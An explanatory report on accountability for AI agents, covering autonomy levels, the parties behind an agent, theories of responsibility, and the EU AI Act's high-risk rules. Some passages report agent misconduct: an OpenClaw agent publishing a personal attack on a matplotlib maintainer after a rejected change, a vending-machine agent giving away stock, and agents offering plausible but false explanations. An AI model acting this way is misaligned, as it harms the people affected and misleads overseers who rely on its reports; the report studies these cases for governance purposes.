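# Transparency and accountability duties for general-purpose AI agents, and why they are hard to meet

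## AI agents and the duties owed for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools that change something outside itself, with limited human supervision. An agent can go beyond explaining a shop's refund policy, as a chatbot would, and look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. Companies already sell agents for customer service, bookkeeping, software development and recruitment. Legislators and regulators increasingly require the companies that build and use AI systems to disclose what those systems are and what they do, and to answer for the results. Many of these duties are based on the assumption that someone can describe the product and its use before it is put to work. This assumption fits general-purpose agents poorly because they take on whatever task a user types in.

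People use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and it has no legal definition, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission does find broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. To decide which commercial products to document in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a working test with four requirements. The product had to do most of a task with only occasional input from its user. It had to pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to have write access to a computer and be able to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. They add that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply human-like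 intention.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. The model alone can only write, so agents need other components to turn its writing into action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, lists these components. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. A memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools let the agent search a database, edit a file, send a message or make a payment, and protocols standardise how it communicates with those tools and with other agents. The regulator revised the guide in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*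 (2026).

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take without asking the user. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lets users of its products set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can therefore let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Engineers call the software that holds all this together the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the cycle it runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the user's goal and the history so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool, for example to search a folder or send a message. The harness checks the request against the permissions, then carries it out, refuses it or asks a person. It adds the result to the history and sends everything back to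 the model, which produces the next step. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer, a person stops it, or the harness reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds. In a long job, the history outgrows what the model can take in at once, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If nobody keeps the original, an auditor may be unable to tell what information the model had at a given step.

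Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, choose a category and file the claim. The company's system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Once the user agrees, the agent changes its plan to fit the policy, although no programmer wrote these extra steps into the software.

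The detour distinguishes an agent from a scripted workflow, an older kind of automation in which a developer fixes the order of the steps and calls on the model at set points. An agent's developer can't write out the steps in this way, only the conditions under which the model may choose them. Liu observes that this changes where oversight can be applied. Many products combine the two, with an agent running at some steps of a scripted workflow.

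The harness also affects how well an agent performs, so a document that describes only the model leaves out a good part of the agent. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a 2022 model from OpenAI, was put in a loop that let it revise its work. Its score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Those models are long obsolete, but newer tests that keep the task the same and change the harness still find that results change.

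### Autonomy and generality

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles, and to the levels of driving automation that car makers and regulators now use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a common reference for AI agents, defines autonomy as how far the designers let an agent operate without its user, and names five levels after the user's remaining role. Its running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

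- L1, the user as operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code.
- L2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- L3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and carries out the research over a long stretch and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
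- L4, the user as approver. The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or comes to an action that needs a sign-off.
- L5, the user as observer. The agent produces the finished report alone. The user can watch a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can run at L1 if its makers have it wait for the user at each step. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the reach of the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and can do little harm. An agent with access to a company's bank account could do much more harm, even if its autonomy is low because it asks the user before acting. The Singapore guide makes the same distinction between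 an agent's autonomy and its "action-space", the range of actions open to it.

An agent's level of autonomy also depends on how people use it, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Still, the same product with the same documentation can operate at quite different levels of autonomy for different users.

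Generality is the range of distinct tasks that a system can perform. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Some scholars tie generality to autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which more general systems make higher levels of autonomy possible. Distinguishing the two is still useful because they create different difficulties for anyone describing an agent. The maker of a highly autonomous agent that only reorders printer paper can list its few possible uses, but the maker of an office agent that both drafts contracts and sorts job applications can't list everything it might be used for.

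### Transparency, accountability and liability

A transparency duty is an obligation to give a particular audience specified information about an AI system, and different audiences want different information. A user needs to know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and when to step in. An affected third party (someone affected by the agent's actions who neither set it up nor instructed it) needs to learn first that an agent was involved, then whose it was and how to object. A business partner that builds on another company's model wants technical documentation, test results and notice of changes. Regulators need evidence they can check against a rule. For the public, including journalists and researchers, information about risks and incidents across many deployments is more useful than the details of any one.

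*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that current practice serves these groups unevenly. The researchers surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of the users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. These percentages are a rough guide to agents, because the researchers recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts and asked about generative AI in general. The survey also had no separate group for affected third parties, who are the hardest audience to recruit because many of them do not know they are affected.

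Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* that overseeing agents depends on information about where, why, how and by whom they are used. They call this visibility and distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a given output. A company might publish a great deal about how its model works without disclosing where its agents are running.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 paper on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or an interest group, and each tends to ask for different information and judge by different standards. The consequences may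 be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely supplying information.

By this definition, a company that posts a system card (a document that reports a system's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards) on its website has been transparent but not yet accountable to anyone. It becomes accountable when a particular body can demand the explanation, judge it inadequate and act on that judgment. Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor explains what it has already done. Records are therefore important, and a description written before the product's release cannot replace them.

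Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to AI in *No One to Blame*. The actors are the people and organisations that design, develop and use a system, and the forums include regulatory bodies. When several actors are involved, a forum may struggle to establish who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is narrower than accountability. In Bovens's scheme, civil remedies of this kind are one of several possible consequences of being held to account. Accountability and liability can each occur without the other. A company can settle a claim and pay the injured person without ever explaining what went wrong, while an ombudsman can question an agency and publish a damning report without the power to order payment. Someone whom an AI agent has turned down for a job may care more about the explanation than the money,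 or the reverse, and a law that provides for one does not necessarily provide for the other.

### The parties

An agent usually involves several companies. The model provider develops the underlying general-purpose model. The system provider builds a product around it, including the harness, and sells it under its own name. Tool suppliers run the outside services that the agent calls on, such as email, payments or a booking site. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, except for purely personal use. One company may hold several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude Code. The agent's actions can also affect third parties.

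Terms vary between authors, which can mislead. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that operates an agent and serves it to users. Under the EU AI Act, that company will often be the provider, and the deployer is its customer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the system, and each provider has separate obligations.

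### A hypothetical case: the hiring backlog

Suppose a small firm has two vacancies and a few hundred unread applications. The office manager opens a general-purpose office agent and types "clear the hiring backlog". The agent uses one company's model, a second company's platform and a third company's mail tool. The manager has connected it to the applications folder, the shared inbox and the calendar, and has allowed it to read, send and book without asking, which puts it at about L4. Nobody has written down what the firm is looking for. By the end of the afternoon, the agent has read and ranked the applications, filled the calendar with interviews and sent most of the applicants a polite refusal.

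This example is invented, but each step is ordinary. Nannini and colleagues list the same actions (screening CVs, ranking candidates, drafting rejections, and scheduling through a calendar) as typical of commercial recruitment agents, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. However, nobody sold the agent in this example as a recruitment agent.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
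| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model; the content of each request that reaches it | The model's training, updates and terms of use | Which requests form one job; whether a person later checked the ranking; what became of the candidates |
| System provider (the platform) | Its harness and default instructions; the agent's tool calls, if it keeps them | Default permissions, approval prompts, how long logs last | How the model provider trained the model; what the firm wants in a candidate; anything that happens off the platform |
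| Tool supplier (the mail service) | The messages, addresses and sending times | Access keys and sending limits | The instruction, the applications and the ranking |
| Deployer (the firm) | Its vacancies, its instruction, the emails and bookings that resulted | Whether to use the agent, which accounts to connect, which actions need approval | How the model provider tested the model; why one candidate ranked above another |
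| Affected third party (a candidate) | The application and the reply | Whether to respond or complain | Whether an agent read the application, how it ranked, which companies took part |

Even a model provider can lack basic information about what its customers' agents do, as Anthropic's own account shows. Anthropic analysed close to a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through its programming interface, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. It reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session, except in its own products. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place. An agent that looked wholly autonomous to Anthropic may have had a person checking its output later.

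Chan and colleagues add that a tool supplier knows only about the calls to its own service. Whoever runs the agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, but may choose not to store them, to protect users' privacy. In the hiring case, the platform therefore has the fullest record and the firm knows the purpose, and neither has both unless they share information. Even a complete record from one firm might not be enough. Chan and colleagues suggest that when an agent hires for a company over a long period, the worst effects of a biased ranking may become apparent only when someone examines the use of such agents across many companies.

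Suppose a regulator had asked the platform company a month earlier to describe what its agent would do for this firm. The company would have faced two difficulties. The first is that the agent's conduct is hard to specify in advance, because the model decides its steps as it goes, based on material it has not yet read. The agent might rank by years of experience or by resemblance to the current staff, and the one-line instruction permits either. The Singapore guide says developers will find it hard to test all possible outcomes before deployment, and it recommends a gradual release with continuous monitoring.

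The setting is just as hard to specify. Chan and colleagues point out that tests before release do not account for users and deployers later connecting new tools, writing new prompts or retraining the model for their own purposes. Anthropic similarly concludes from its usage data that the model, the user and the product together produce an agent's autonomy, so no evaluation before deployment can fully characterise it. The platform company could not have known when it wrote its documentation that an office manager would connect a folder of job applications.

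## Theories of who can answer for an autonomous agent

A rejected candidate may want someone to answer for what the office agent did with the firm's job applications, even though nobody could have described it in advance. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons to doubt that anyone can answer for it. Some concern how hard it is to find the responsible person, and others suggest that there isn't one. Most replies accept that agents are unpredictable but deny that this excuses everyone involved.

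### Many hands and three other barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that society's growing reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, restates these barriers for machine learning. The argument starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and the action was faulty. People are accountable, in Nissenbaum's sense, when they step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for.

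- Many hands. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to trace the harm to any one person's action.
- Bugs. Developers describe software errors as unavoidable, so nobody treats an error as a faulty action.
- The computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine as if it were a moral actor and overlook the humans who could answer.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies disclaim responsibility for their products, typically in terms of service that the user accepts with a click.

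Nissenbaum concluded that more and more harms would occur for which nobody stepped forward, sometimes out of real puzzlement and sometimes out of evasion.

All four barriers could arise in the hiring case. Several companies contributed to the refusals. The platform company could call a skewed ranking a known limitation of AI and point to its terms of service, and the office manager could blame the agent. These barriers make fault harder to find or admit, but someone may still be at fault. An investigator with everyone's records might establish that the manager had let the agent send mail without asking for approval, and that the platform company had offered this setting without a warning. Cooper and colleagues likewise treat the barriers as ones that better practice can weaken.

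Agents probably raise these barriers, though. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that requiring providers to disclose more does not fix the resulting fragmentation. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the failures involved more than a single wrong output. A developer looking for the bug would have had to examine a long series of decisions about stock and prices, many of them competent.

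### The responsibility gap

A more radical argument is that in some cases no one is at fault. Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before agents were built on language models.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who had control. The operator answers for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual.
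3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias uses a candle to show how responsibility is normally divided between a product's owner and its manufacturer. If the candle burns the house down in ordinary use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. He then imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. Societies already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault and spread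 the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias worries that such cases will multiply, because he thinks we cannot do without learning machines.

Matthias's claim about prediction applies fairly well to current agents, even though most of them, unlike his examples, run on a model that typically stays fixed while they work. An agent's memory, its instructions and the files it reads can all change what it does next. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user of an agent sets the goal while the software determines the means, so its actions can surprise everyone.

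The weak point in Matthias's argument is how much a person must foresee to be responsible. He is right that nobody foresaw the particular act. But if foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, the responsibility gap mostly closes, since a lift manufacturer knows that some passengers will wait too long. Matthias rejects this reply because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a given error, so statistics cannot settle who is responsible for that error. They are still relevant to who is responsible for installing the lifts. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one for a law about agents.

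His claim that we cannot do without such machines is also persuasive in some cases, such as a vehicle exploring Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. It is less so for the office manager, who could have read the applications.

### The moral crumple zone

People assign blame after an accident whether or not it is fair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

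Elish argues that the operator of an automated system shares control over it with designers, managers and the automation itself. But regulations, safety certificates and news coverage still treat the operator as the one in charge. When the system fails, the operator gets more blame than their share of control warrants.

Her first case is the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe was clogging and had kept the reactor running.

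Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its Pitot tubes, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misread the situation. American reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the tubes on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Decades of research show that people handle such sudden handovers badly, but certification does not cover the handover itself, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

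Elish chose the accidents as illustrations, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced, and the operators were partly to blame. She writes about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients' lawyers sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the story became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely when an accident makes news at once and the operator could see that something was wrong.

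Approval prompts can put an agent's user in a similar position. Suppose the platform had asked the office manager to approve 300 refusals in one batch, without giving the reasons for them. A busy manager might well have clicked "approve", and the record would then have shown a human decision. Reed and colleagues warn that people in this role may stop exercising independent judgement and approve whatever the software suggests.

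### Delegation and incomplete instructions

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, has another, the agent, act on their behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this economic theory and the common law of agency, which governs such relationships, to AI agents. Its argument has five steps.

1. The principal often knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing.
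2. No instruction covers every situation, so the agent must have some discretion.
3. Principals usually manage human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement.
4. These methods may work poorly on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.
5. People who delegate to an AI agent may therefore be unable to make sure that it acts as they would wish.

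Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it must report back or seek consent, or whether it may delegate some of the work to other agents. "Clear the hiring backlog" is just as incomplete. The manager may have assumed that a person would look at the list before any rejections went out, but didn't include this in the instruction.

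Human employees, such as recruiters, also work from incomplete instructions, and regulated businesses have always been responsible for their staff. Kolt's argument therefore shows that the principal has limited control, but not that the principal has no responsibility. Reed and colleagues reply that an agent is less predictable than an employee. It may confuse correlation with causation, take risks that its user would not, or give a plausible but false explanation of a decision.

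A human recruiter can also answer for what happened. The firm can question or dismiss the recruiter, and in some cases a candidate can sue. When software replaces the recruiter, all the responsibility has to fall on the people who supplied or used the software. Kolt calls for technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to assign liability for them.

### Unaccountability as a built-in property

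The most sweeping recent argument is *No One to Blame* (Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026), which disputes the idea that accountability for AI fails only because of barriers that reform could remove.

1. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor capable of answering to a forum. Institutions confer this status, much as they make someone a company director.
2. In some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no available actor has that capacity.
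3. No amount of effort within such an arrangement can then produce accountability. The arrangement itself has to change.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 conditions that can produce it. One is an agent that creates further agents, so that the chain of actors grows faster than anyone can trace it. Another is a person who has formal responsibility but no authority to intervene. A third, found in the interviews but not the papers, is that the people building a system have never come across the standards meant to guide them. The conditions can reinforce each other. Commercial secrecy, for example, makes a system more opaque, which makes it harder to supervise in real time.

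Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and found 17 of them. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on them. The agent had been using an identity that seemed human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it.

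That number is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the conditions, such as lacking legal personhood or being unable to learn from punishment, hold for any software. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw was an extreme choice, and they relied on three public sources. The hidden operator was a serious obstacle to accountability, but a registration requirement might remove that obstacle.

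They also qualify the theory by placing its conditions on a continuum. A company can deal with some of them by naming a responsible person. Others, such as the pull of profit, would take new rules or incentives. At the far end, no reform can make software experience punishment, but the law can still make humans liable regardless of fault or restrict where such systems operate. One of their interviewees compared AI to a dog, since a person bitten by a dog sues its owner. The claim that no effort can help is therefore convincing only where people expect the AI itself to answer for its actions. The more useful finding is that accountability can be missing before any harm occurs, so a regulator or a customer can check for it in advance.

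### Responsibility without blame

One reply to these arguments separates being responsible from being at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a "positive" account, on which responsibility consists of duties that come with a role or relationship. A parent, for example, has to deal with a window their child broke. Cooper and colleagues combine ideas about blame with Bovens's definition of accountability. They point out that an institution may designate someone as accountable because that person can pay, can explain what happened or holds a senior position. A company officer, for example, may have to explain an engineer's mistake.

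If roles can create duties, the rejected candidate still has someone to ask even when no one is to blame. This partly answers Matthias, who mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. His complaint about unfairness is much stronger against condemning or punishing people for what they could not control than against requiring a company to explain a decision, correct it or pay for the damage, particularly if the company profits from the agent and can insure against the cost.

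But assigning responsibility by role can also create a crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for failures they had little control over. A US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the automation does. Elish cites this rule as an example of responsibility staying with one person even as control is spread more widely. Assigning responsibility by role is fair only if whoever holds the role has enough information and authority to carry out its duties.

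Another theory, from Reed and colleagues, bases responsibility on the decision to deploy an agent. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the "controller" is whoever determines why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that a controller that hands these choices to an agent has still made a decision about them and cannot disown the results. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, holding that an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output. UK financial regulators have not yet settled how far an agent's autonomy might excuse a firm.

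This reply is compatible with much of what Matthias says. The hiring firm chose to let unpredictable software send refusals. It can answer for taking that risk, even though it did not choose to reject any particular candidate unfairly and even if nobody could have foreseen the individual result. How much it should answer for is less clear. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents and faulty machines usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. Where reasonable care must be judged, they suggest asking whether the AI performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation.

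The deployer may have no way of knowing about some risks, because a supplier may keep what it knows confidential or be unaware that it has created a risk. Other risks appear only when several companies' products work together. Reed and colleagues conclude that current regulation leaves users liable for risks that they cannot understand or control. It may even discourage users from monitoring their agents closely, because doing so collects evidence against them and removes their ability to plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which supplies AI, funded the research, though this proposal would presumably add to its own duties.

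### A human party for every harm

In 2023, OpenAI published an early proposal for dividing these responsibilities, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. It argues that the main purpose of assigning accountability is to give people an incentive to prevent harm. It therefore calls for at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A human entity can be an individual, a company or another legal entity, but not an AI system on its own.

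"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The company operating the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to give the agent spending power, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and whoever ends up paying may not have been able to prevent the purchase.

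Shavit and colleagues therefore propose that society agree on baseline practices for each party. They suggest seven, including testing whether an agent suits the task, limiting what it can do, monitoring it automatically and making sure people can switch it off. After an accident, one could ask whose departure from the baseline allowed the harm.

The two parts of the proposal are not fully consistent. If every party follows the agreed practices and the agent still buys the ticket, nobody has departed from the baseline, but the principle requires that someone be accountable. Resolving this would take a further rule, such as liability without fault for the company that operates the agent. Shavit and colleagues say that they have no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

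The words "uncompensated" and "direct" also narrow the principle. Payment satisfies it, so it is closer to liability than to accountability. It would not obviously cover a gradual narrowing of who gets interviews across many firms, because that could happen without any single agent directly causing it. Still, the principle rules out the outcome feared in most of the sceptical arguments, in which a person suffers a clear loss and every company involved blames someone else.

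### Agents that give accounts

The software itself might do some of the answering. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) consider what agents would need to demand accounts from one another and give them. The process they describe has much the same elements as Bovens's definition: a report, a debate about it and a judgement that may bring a sanction.

To take part, an agent would have to work out which actions it might need to justify and what information to keep. An agent owed an account would need to recognise when to ask for one. Suppose the hiring firm ran a second agent to check recruitment decisions. It could ask the first why it had ranked one candidate below another, challenge the answer and send back a revised procedure before any refusals went out. Cranefield and Oren expect exchanges like this to help a system improve and to spread norms among its members.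 The other replies mostly concern what people do after the damage, while this one adds checks between software agents, which can question each other faster and in greater volume than any human supervisor could.

Accountability between agents would not remove the need for a human party. Cranefield and Oren do not suggest that it would, and they explicitly set aside accountability within the organisations that develop and deploy AI. An agent has no money of its own to compensate a rejected candidate, and a sanction between two programs does not help that candidate unless the result binds a person or company. An agent's apology may also do little to change its behaviour. In the matplotlib incident, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting changes to other projects. A checking agent may also accept a plausible but false explanation, and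 experiments on diffused responsibility in agent teams are relevant to how well agents check each other.

### Responsibility and the power to prevent harm

None of the sceptical arguments rules out assigning responsibility for what an agent does. In the hiring case, the law could hold the firm responsible, because the firm chose to use the agent, the candidate already knows who the firm is, and the firm can reopen the applications. If the firm did not foresee the ranking, that is a reason not to condemn it, but it could still have to explain the ranking and pay compensation.

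Placing responsibility on someone who could have prevented the harm is harder, because the power to prevent it was divided among three parties. The manager could have written down what the firm was looking for, or insisted on approving each refusal. The platform company could have made approval the default for bulk messages to strangers. The model provider could have trained its model to ask for selection criteria before ranking people. But each lacked information that the others had.

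A law that makes the firm answer for everything gives the candidate a clear place to complain, but it gives the platform company little reason to change its defaults unless the firm can recover its losses from that company or take its business elsewhere. Dividing responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm would give every company in the chain a reason to act. But a court or regulator would then need to establish what each company knew and could have done at the time, and the companies themselves hold much of that information.

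## What the EU AI Act requires and where agents do not fit it

The EU AI Act assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong by giving each company behind an AI system a role, such as provider or deployer, with duties attached. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages until August 2028, and several of those most relevant to agents are only months old or do not apply yet. The evidence so far is mostly the text of the Act and its official guidance, which describe what companies must do but don't show whether they do it.

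The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient because an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The duties of the companies behind an agent depend on whether the agent is high-risk, who counts as its provider, how capable the underlying model is and whether the agent deals directly with people.

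### Classification by intended purpose

The Act's most extensive duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, ensure that it keeps logs and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also write technical documentation that authorities can use to assess compliance, and instructions for deployers that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may become dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers usually assess their own compliance. The Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances, and no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale.

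A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. The second is that its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the courts. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

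Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act treats any other use as misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it. These definitions suit a product with one job, since the seller of a CV-screening program can't plausibly deny that it is for recruitment. But the seller of an office agent could describe it as a tool for everyday office work and never mention recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it was unsettled whether such a description would keep the agent out of the high-risk category, or whether authorities could consider how people used it.

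Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose would then include those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The provider would have to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

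The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for uses including human resources and recruitment. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it in a high-risk way, because the provider must assess its intended use before putting it on the market. The draft also treats agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company can't escape the rules by having one agent read job applications, another rank them and another write the letters.

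The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also appear to still be a draft. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

If the final version keeps this rule, the maker of a general-purpose agent can either accept that the agent is high-risk or exclude every listed use in all its materials. Accepting the classification is demanding because the draft asks the provider to describe the system's functions and intended uses unambiguously. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The maker of a recruitment agent could compile one, but the maker of an office agent could at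 best list broad categories, because customers decide what to connect to it.

Excluding the listed uses is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements, so many providers will probably try it. The draft requires them to describe the limits consistently but not to block the excluded uses. An agent could therefore stay out of the high-risk category and still rank job applicants for any customer who ignores those limits.

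Even a well-described use can be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, conducted before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of the 106 AI uses they examined. Agents' uses can also be hard to classify because their work moves between settings. An agent that analyses leases is an ordinary business tool, but if one of the leases becomes the subject of a lawsuit, the same analysis may resemble evaluating evidence for a court.

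None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because national authorities and technical standards were behind schedule. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

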